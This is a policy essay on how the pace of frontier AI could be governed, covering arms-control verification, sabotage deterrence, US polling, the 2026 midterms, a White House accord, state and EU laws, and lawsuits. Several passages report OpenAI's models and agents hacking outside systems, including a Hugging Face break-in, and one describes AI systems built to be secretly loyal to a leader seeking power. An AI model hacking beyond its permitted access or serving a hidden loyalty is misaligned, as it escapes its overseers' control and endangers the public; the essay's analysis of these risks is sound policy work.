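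The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) shows how much inspection rivals will accept. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1991, and it limited each to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. They exchanged lists of their weapons and the weapons' locations. Inspectors could arrive at short notice, choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk and checked vehicles large enough to carry a missile. The Americans cut up the B-52 bombers they scrapped and left the pieces in the open so that Soviet, and later Russian, satellites could photograph them.

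Both sides met START's limits by December 2001. Verification worked partly because a few hidden missiles would have made little difference to a country that already faced thousands. Inspectors therefore only needed to detect violations large enough to matter, early enough for the other side to respond.

That standard explains why AI may be harder. Let *G* be what a state gains by cheating successfully, *L* what it loses if its rival catches it, and *d* the chance of being caught. Cheating does not pay if

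*d* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If the gain from cheating undetected is a quarter of the loss from being caught, a 20 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the gain is four times the loss, inspectors need an 80 percent chance of detecting the secret system, and they must find it before it is ready. A state that expected superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage might think the gain is far larger than that.

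The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, from the same period, is a cautionary example. It bans microbes and toxins in types and quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", but it did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected another of breaking the ban could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that secretly developed biological weapons with tens of thousands of staff. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), Matthew Meselson and colleagues mapped where the victims had been and found that the locations lay in a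 narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Russia then agreed to let American and British experts visit its biological sites, but never opened the military ones. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system of inspections for the convention, partly because it feared that inspections would put its companies' secrets and its defensive research at risk.

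AI has something in common with each case:

| | START | Biological Weapons Convention | Limit on AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors look for | Missiles, bombers and submarines | Microbes and ordinary laboratory equipment | Chips and what they are computing |
| Civilian use | Very little | Medicine and food | Most of the economy |
| Effect of a small violation | Minor | Possibly serious | Possibly decisive |
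| Checks | Extensive | None | None yet |

Advanced chips, like missiles, can be counted and come from few factories, so they are easier for inspectors to track than microbes. But the chips themselves are legal and can run either permitted or prohibited calculations, just as a fermentation tank can make either vaccine or anthrax. The comparison with both treaties fails once a dangerous model exists, because a government can destroy a missile while its rival watches but cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a model.

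States also have less time to reach an agreement on AI. START took nine years to negotiate, three more to enter into force and another seven to carry out. AI companies release better models every few months, so an agreement negotiated at that pace would describe obsolete technology.

Inspections can also break down when countries quarrel. New START, a later treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The two countries stopped them during the Covid pandemic in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023 after invading Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. An AI agreement would need to specify what each country may do if inspections stop.

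### Promising not to use an advantage

If the two countries cannot agree to hold back, the country in the lead could try to convince the other that it has nothing to fear. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might do this. By "restraint" they mean that the United States would build powerful AI but commit not to use it to threaten another country's survival ("trampling"), rather than that it would develop AI more slowly. The purpose is to make a rival less likely to attack before the AI is ready. They argue that governments should compare this strategy with others, but do not claim that it is the best.

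A president could make assurances more credible by publicly promising to respect other countries' sovereignty, because breaking the promise would damage America's reputation. Political scientists call this "tying hands". Other measures, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, would make it difficult or impossible for a president to violate that sovereignty, even if he or she wanted to. They also discuss writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave.

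They identify two reasons a rival might not believe any of this. First, power can shift. A bad reputation harms a country that needs allies and trade, but might do little harm to one that nobody could resist. An aggressive government could therefore keep its promises until it had the decisive system and then break them. Second, intentions can change. A new president may want different things, and the same president may become more ambitious when domination looks possible. A company can also rewrite a model's rules of behaviour in an afternoon.

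Assurance looks easier once the rival's own uncertainty comes in. Suppose that a Chinese leader thinks there is a chance *p* that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, and a chance *t* that it would use it to destroy the Chinese state. Losing the state would cost 100, and a war that prevented this would cost 30. War then looks worthwhile only if

100*pt* > 30.

The United States has to bring *t* below 30 percent if the leader is certain that the advantage is coming, but only below 75 percent if *p* is 40 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate Patell and Guest's point that an assurance can prevent a war without being fully convincing. The assurance may also need to last only until the rival expects to catch up.

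One objection is that the United States should not make concessions to adversaries. Patell and Guest reply that avoiding a ruinous war benefits Americans, and that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory. A more practical difficulty is that American officials keep signalling that they do not want restraint. A Chinese planner who heard Trump say that whoever wins AI wins, and read the Pentagon's demand for models it could use for any lawful purpose, would need strong evidence to believe an American promise of restraint. Even the work of American companies may make such a promise harder to believe. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers saw it as a sign of American state power.

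### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states restrain one another through threats instead of trust. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might disrupt a training run with a cyberattack or, at the extreme, bomb the data centre. The prospect of sabotage would deter states from making such a bid. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the situation of the leading AI powers.

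Rivals would have a motive to act whether or not the project's owner kept control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman used much the same reasoning to warn that a race could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, hope that the fear of sabotage will prevent the race if governments prepare. To prepare, states would tell each other in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside the centres to avoid panic.

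The proposal needs no treaty, which is a great advantage. But MAIM requires a state to attack a project that has not yet hurt anyone, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an unmistakable act, the use of a bomb. Nobody knows which training run would justify an attack. If the threshold is vague, one state may cross it by accident, and another may attack an ordinary commercial project.

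Sabotage may also fail to stop the work. Bombing a data centre does not destroy the researchers' knowledge or copies of the weights stored elsewhere. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger and more secret nuclear programme. A state that feared sabotage might likewise hide its chips in small military sites, which would make any later agreement harder to check.

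Deterrence also depends on how fast a project moves. If a project needs *T* months to reach a decisive capability, and rivals manage an effective act of sabotage at random times, once every *m* months on average, the chance that the project finishes undisturbed is *e*^(−*T*/*m*). With *m* at three months, a six-month project has a 14 percent chance and a one-month project a 72 percent chance. Deterrence is therefore weakest when AI improves itself rapidly, which is also when a decisive advantage is most plausible.

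Finally, the threat has to be believable, and attacking a data centre in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power. Patell and Guest note that experts differ widely on how likely a state is to start a preventive war over AI, with Hendrycks and colleagues among those who consider it most likely. MAIM would not deter a determined government if the sceptics are right, but if Hendrycks and colleagues are right, the threat is credible and a misjudged training run could start a war.

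Deterrence and inspection both require knowledge of a rival's data centres. A government can neither sabotage nor inspect a site it cannot find, and it is less likely to assume the worst about a large civilian site it can see into. The United States and China could therefore begin by exchanging lists of their largest data centres, before agreeing whether to use the lists for inspection or deterrence.

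## Who decides the pace: voters, governments and companies

The United States and China could exchange lists of data centres only if each chose to. In China, the Communist Party would make that decision without an election. In the United States, the president, Congress, the states, the courts and the AI companies can all affect how fast AI develops.

A democratic decision about the pace of AI would need an informed public choice, elected bodies able to act on it, and the power to enforce the decision and revise it later. Irreversibility matters most for revision, because even if voters replace a government that passed a bad AI law, they can't take back a model that thousands of people have copied.

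### What Americans want

In September 2026, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too quickly and only 8 percent said too slowly, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) chose "too quickly". The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September.

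Fewer people want to stop AI development than to slow it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, adults chose among four options for American AI companies. Forty-seven percent wanted the companies to slow down, and 30 percent wanted them to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

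Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, in which a temporary ban won easily against no regulation but lost badly to mandatory safety standards. Other polls asked different questions. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll about a pause, and *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll that contrasted caution with speed. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for restraint, asked about an immediate pause.

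| Poll | People asked | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or have no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | Four options on pace | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
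| Politico (Landymore), September 2026 | Over 2,000 adults | Pause because AI is now advanced enough | 48% agree |
| Fox News (Balara), December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | US adults | Pause immediately until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds in favour |

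Support for the ban fell from 63 to 21 percent among the same people when the alternative changed, so campaigners on either side could accurately quote a figure that suits them. The standards option may have gained support because its wording mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control. The AI Policy Institute also recruited people who volunteer for online surveys, so its exact percentages are less reliable than AP-NORC's. But the pattern fits the Quinnipiac result. Most people want binding limits, and many accept a ban if the only alternative is no limits at all.

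Some of the most popular demands may be impossible to meet. In the same June survey, 86 percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, though the question did not specify how it would work. Nobody can guarantee to switch off a model whose weights are public, so the demand, taken literally, would forbid companies to publish the weights of their most powerful models. The survey also found that 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. Agree-or-disagree questions like these tend to produce high agreement because they mention no drawbacks. A later poll that asked directly about building superintelligence found a smaller majority, with just over half of voters opposed, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026).

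#### How the answers change when pollsters mention China

People seem more willing to slow AI development than to let their country fall behind. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that the public was split in the Politico poll on whether slowing down was acceptable if the country might fall behind, even though 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The Fox News question also mentioned China, but it did not tell people that the United States might lose its lead by being cautious.

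Competing with China is still not most people's main concern. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China. Supporters of acceleration can fairly say that respondents could rate both goals as important. If the two goals conflict, the Politico result is a better guide to public opinion, and it shows no clear majority for either side.

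Voters are also divided about the international cooperation a joint slowdown would need. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a May Fox News survey of 1,002 registered voters. They preferred protecting the public to promoting innovation by 80 to 19 percent, but only 51 percent wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while 49 percent wanted it to act alone. Six in 10 Democrats favored coordination, and 6 in 10 Republicans favored acting alone.

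#### How informed the choice is

Many Americans are mistaken or unsure about which country leads in AI. In a survey from 22 to 28 June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked US adults which country was more advanced in developing AI. Thirty-six percent named China, 12 percent named the United States, 18 percent thought they were level, and 33 percent were not sure. By Epoch AI's measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. The question was broad, and China does lead in some uses of AI, such as factory automation. Even so, people who think China is already ahead will judge the downsides of a slowdown differently from those who think it is seven months behind.

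Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls are designed for this problem. Organisers choose ordinary people at random, give them balanced information and time to question experts, and then ask for their views. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University held a deliberative poll on generative AI with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Belgium convened a panel of 60 citizens in 2024 to discuss AI in the European Union. The Meta participants mainly considered how chatbots should behave, and the Belgian panel discussed AI policy in general, so neither exercise helps much in predicting whether informed voters would accept a higher risk of losing to China in return for a lower risk of losing control.

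A deliberative poll could ask that. Organisers could tell participants how large the American lead is, explain why estimates differ, and let advocates of a halt, of pacing and of acceleration answer their questions. The result would not bind anyone, but it would be much better evidence of what the public wants than a forced choice in an online survey.

### How much voters care

Politicians may lose few votes by ignoring a majority that cares little about the issue. In a July 2026 survey by Puck (2026), 2 percent of voters named AI as the country's most important issue, and 4 percent put it first or second. The survey predates September's calls for a slowdown. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 74 percent expected AI to become a more important political issue.

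People seem to feel more strongly about data centres than about the risks of frontier models. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed about 1,300 adults, mostly the same people each time, in February and March and again in June and July. Opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49 to 61 percent. The share who thought government had done too little to regulate AI rose only from 65 to 68 percent, which could be due to chance.

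Neither party has persuaded the public that it would handle AI well. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican advantage in a New York Times/Siena poll. Two weeks later, an AP-NORC poll found that 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Only 31 percent approved of Trump's handling of AI.

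People trust the companies even less. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. According to Gallup (2026), 27 percent trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent a year earlier. Yet 54 percent of voters in the May Fox News poll wanted the technology industry to have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI. These findings could be consistent if people want companies to answer for their products but not to write the rules.

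### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 elections were the first in which AI companies and their investors spent heavily. Much of the money went through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose early donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, opposed what it considered excessive AI regulation. A rival network, Public First, supported AI safeguards, and Anthropic gave $20 million to one of its groups. AI groups had spent tens of millions of dollars by late September, according to *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Terpstra, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI super PACs had changed their tactics before the vote because of a backlash in both parties.

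Crypto and AI companies' super PACs did badly in close races. The two industries together spent $250 million on the election, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). By 4 November, news organisations had called 12 competitive races in which the super PACs were active, and the side they supported had lost nine. Of the $103 million they had spent on those 12 races, $74.7 million (73 percent) supported the losing side. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

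Public First had an interest in saying so. Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow thinks anger over data centres helped them (*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026). But in such a year, most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs might have lost without any argument about AI. White's totals also include crypto money, so they don't measure the AI industry alone. And a voter who opposes a data centre because of noise or electricity bills has not expressed a view on how fast OpenAI should train its next model.

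Campaign money can also buy influence without deciding an election. White (2026) points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the super PACs won every race that their candidates were always going to win. The winners of those safe seats will still vote on AI laws, and may be more willing to meet donors who helped them. AI money may therefore still matter in Congress, even though the results show that it could not reliably overcome an unfavourable election.

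### Self-policing under the White House accord

The federal government's main response to the incidents of 2026 was voluntary. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, the companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of control:

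1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, during training and in use. Companies should also prevent models from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company does the same.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

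The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The layers resemble the checks that banks and large companies run on their own finances, and they could help with failures like those at OpenAI, where staff noticed a warning but did not stop the exercises. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The executives would have found it harder to ignore a board committee that received those warnings directly.

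But the accord sets no limit on capability or speed, creates no new legal duties and contains no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. The accord mentions that laws might eventually make its measures compulsory, and Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start". If an auditor finds a dangerous fault in a model and the board decides to release it anyway, the accord does not require the company to get a public official's approval or even to inform one.

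Some industry leaders would go a little further. In summer 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed an industry body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. Altman and Musk praised the idea, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress under the supervision of a government agency. An AI version without such a law or agency would have much less power over its members.

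The same government had already been much stricter. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next one. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal talks. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or an ordinary agency rule. When officials bargain case by case, the public cannot easily tell whether they favor companies they like.

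### What state and European laws compel

American states have passed binding AI rules that Congress has not. The table compares these state laws with the European Union's AI Act. The dates and duties for New York and Illinois come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | In force | What large frontier developers must do |
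|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Meet similar duties and, from 2028, pay for an independent audit every year |
| European Union, AI Act | In stages since 2024 | Assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable models and report serious incidents |

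None of the three state laws requires a company to ask permission before it trains or releases a model, and none sets a level of danger at which it must stop. Under SB 53, a company must follow the framework it has published, so California can fine a company that promises to halt in certain conditions and then carries on. But the company writes the framework and may change it if it publishes the new version with its reasons. The risk of a fine therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training less than two months after SB 53 took effect, although it gave other reasons.

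The fines are small. New York's reach $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any developer the law covers, since it applies only to those with revenue over $500 million. Publicity may matter more, because a reported incident gives legislators, customers and courts evidence they would otherwise lack. OpenAI took a week to recognise its own agents, and a 72-hour reporting deadline would encourage companies to keep better watch.

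In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers of the largest AI models from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before training a model, they would also have needed a way to shut it down fully. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a rule based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires disclosure instead.

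The EU has more legal power. If the European Commission has serious concerns about a general-purpose model, it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the European market, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is about $15 million, or 15 times New York's maximum for a first violation. But the Commission can't stop an American company from training a model in Texas and using it there. It also can't fully enforce a recall of an open-weight model, because it can't find every downloaded copy.

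Europe's AI Act also shows how easily a slow law can change before it takes effect. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add most of the rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. In July 2026 an amendment postponed duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Supporters can call the change democratic because elected representatives voted for it, though critics can reply that companies get several years to lobby against a rule before it protects anyone.

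### Congress and the fight over state laws

Bills before Congress range from testing requirements to a ban. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would put advanced systems through a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A developer that released a system without taking part could face fines of at least $1 million a day. The Sanders and Casar bill would go furthest by permanently banning superintelligence.

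Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and model evaluators would not have needed a licence. Such a risk is hard to prove when developers discover a system's abilities only through testing. If Barnett is right that nobody can recognise the dangerous threshold in advance, a court might never see that proof in time.

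Amodei's November outline was stricter on both points, with licensed evaluators and a provision letting the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk. Public criticism may have contributed to the change, though Amodei could also have been responding to new evidence. Either way, a leak gave outsiders a chance to object before the company's preferred text became a bill.

Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. The company called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Congress can override, or "preempt", state law, and companies want it to because following one rule costs less than following fifty. They also argue, fairly, that California should not set policy for the whole country. But preemption without a strong federal law would remove the only binding rules that exist. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on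 state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, since a president cannot cancel them by executive order.

Few voters want to stop states from regulating AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 16 percent would bar states from doing so, 50 percent would let them act until Congress does, and 20 percent would let them set their own rules indefinitely. In Annenberg's survey of February and March, 52 percent thought the federal government should take the lead, and 15 percent preferred the states. The two results are consistent if most people want a national law but also want state protections until it passes.

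The polls give little support to Laffin's claim that regulation is lacking because a shared morality has been lost. About 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans in the June survey chose mandatory standards over no regulation. Disagreement among officials and the way Congress works are more likely obstacles. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will control the new Congress, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of both houses.

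### Lawsuits to halt development

Some opponents have gone to court instead of waiting for Congress. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

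Under the law the plaintiffs have chosen, a court can order a company to stop an unfair practice. But private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. Nonprofits have sometimes done this by proving that they spent money responding to it. The plaintiffs would then have to persuade a judge that training a model is itself unfair, even before the model has hurt a customer. A chief executive's warning is useful evidence that a company knew of a risk, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is.

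Four days later, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. This is a more familiar case because it concerns something that has already happened. A win for the state could make companies more careful without giving a judge control over the pace of the whole industry.

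Ramzanali and Lenhart use the term "regulatory debt" for the habit of governing technology with laws written for other purposes. The nonprofits' suit and the June export order both fit that description. A judge could stop five companies but leave a sixth free to continue, and would have no staff to inspect data centres or decide when the danger had passed. Ramzanali and Lenhart would rather have Congress set up an expert agency to require safety tests and transparency, protect data and promote competition.

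### Should company heads set the pace?

Dave Karpf, who studies the public writings of technology executives, objects to Amodei's plan because of who wrote it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere and that the race is dangerous. But Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei asked for a slowdown, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf argues that each of Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they became inconvenient.

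His main example is the embedded evaluators whom Amodei compares to bank supervisors. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it, and that supervisors can threaten heavy fines. Evaluators invited by the company have neither advantage. Karpf also asks who would pay them. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earned a fifth of that for doing similar work alongside its staff, many would eventually apply to Anthropic. If the industry paid them as well as its own staff, they would depend on it. He compares the arrangement to Enron's with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's misleading accounts.

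The evidence since September supports part of this. METR and Redwood published an investigation that embarrassed OpenAI, so outside evaluators on friendly terms with a company can still report unwelcome facts about it. But they needed OpenAI's permission, and no law would have forced the company to admit them. Amodei has since asked Congress to make embedded evaluators compulsory. That would address Karpf's point about legal force but not the one about pay. A law could address pay by charging every frontier developer a fee, having an agency choose the evaluators, and requiring evaluators to wait a year or two before working for a company they had examined.

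Karpf's objection is about who should decide and does not show that a slowdown is a bad idea. The case for public control is also much stronger when a company decides to go ahead than when it decides to wait. Anthropic needed nobody's consent to delay its own training run, because the delay mainly affected its own business. But a company that trains a catastrophically dangerous model puts people at risk without their consent, and they could not undo the result.

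#### Are legislatures too slow?

A common reply is that elected bodies can't keep up. The European Commission could first fine developers of general-purpose models more than five years after it proposed the AI Act. In the United States, most bills never pass. A detailed law on AI models could be out of date before officials applied it.

This is a good argument against writing technical limits into statutes, but legislators can set a goal in law and let an agency act quickly. The Federal Aviation Administration used a power Congress had given it long before to ground the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after the plane's second fatal crash. The Commerce Department acted just as fast against Anthropic. An agency still needs people who understand the technology, and it will make mistakes under pressure, as Anthropic thinks the Commerce Department did. A statute could limit those mistakes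 by requiring published reasons, an appeal to a court within days, and a new decision after a fixed period.

#### Does security require secrecy?

Officials may also argue that they cannot debate the pace of AI in public because the relevant facts include software vulnerabilities, intelligence about China and how model weights are protected. The atomic bomb is a precedent for such secrecy. The US government spent about $2 billion building it during the Second World War, and only a few members of Congress knew what the money was for.

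Rules on AI can be public even when some of the evidence behind them is secret. Congress could publish a limit on training or a waiting period while an agency kept the details of dangerous tests confidential, and the committees that already oversee the intelligence services could examine those details behind closed doors. This sort of oversight has failed before. Most Americans learned only from a leak in 2013 that their government was collecting their telephone records in bulk, although some members of Congress had known. But most facts that bear on the pace of AI are already public, including the size of the largest data centres, the growth in models' abilities and OpenAI's account of its agents. Voters can therefore judge whether to accept a delay without knowing confidential details, such as which flaw a model found in a power grid.

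### Does restraint protect democracy or endanger it?

Advocates of restraint say that it protects later voters' freedom to choose. A later majority can still allow a model that a government has delayed, but no election can reverse the escape of a dangerous model that a government permitted. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that AI could gradually deprive people of political influence, later elections might also have less effect, so a society might have to decide early.

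A short delay may help engineers, but it protects little choice for voters. Americans elect a new House of Representatives every 24 months. If a slowdown postpones a dangerous capability by *d* months, and the capability's arrival date is unrelated to the electoral calendar, the chance that an extra federal election takes place first is *d*/24, up to a maximum of 1. The AI Futures Project expects Anthropic's 14-day wait to delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks, which gives a 2 percent chance. It expects a 60- to 90-day wait to cause a delay of about two months, which gives about 8 percent. The chance is 50 percent for a one-year delay and 100 percent for a two-year delay.

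Even a long delay protects democratic choice only if people use the time to deliberate. Little public deliberation followed the 2023 pause letter, although three years passed before companies built the models that alarmed them in 2026. A delay can also remove options if it lets a rival gain a lasting lead or if a temporary ban never ends. Restraint is therefore easiest to defend on democratic grounds when a law sets an end date, states the conditions for resuming, and funds the tests and public debate needed for the next decision.

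Opponents of restraint say it would strengthen dictatorships. The danger is real if an autocratic government could use a lead in AI to coerce democracies, and it grows the longer a one-sided slowdown lasts. But autocrats can already use existing models to search their citizens' messages and transcribe their calls, and a slowdown at the frontier would not change that.

They also fear that licences would leave AI to a few large firms. If complying with a licence cost $10 million a year, it would take 2 percent of revenue from a company with $500 million in revenue, but only 0.02 percent from one with $50 billion. State laws reduce the problem by exempting smaller developers, but a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would be harder to soften. Such a ban would leave everyone dependent on companies that could raise prices, refuse customers or favour a political party.

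Acceleration can concentrate power too. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that a few technology companies came to dominate search, app stores and cloud computing with little regulation. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a more extreme danger. A leader who wants to seize power has always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse, but someone who controlled AI systems that could do those jobs would need far fewer people. Developers might build systems that are openly or secretly loyal to one leader, or a small group might keep the most capable models for itself.

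The risk of such a seizure depends heavily on the form of restraint. A government that moved frontier AI into a secret military project, or licensed one favoured company, would make a seizure easier. Published rules for how models may be used, outside audits that look for hidden loyalties, and several competing developers would make it harder. Some of these safeguards would slow developers down, but none requires a halt, and an acceleration policy could include them all. Hegseth's strategy for the armed forces makes such safeguards less secure because it lets a board waive any requirement not set by statute, so only Congress can create one that the board could not waive.
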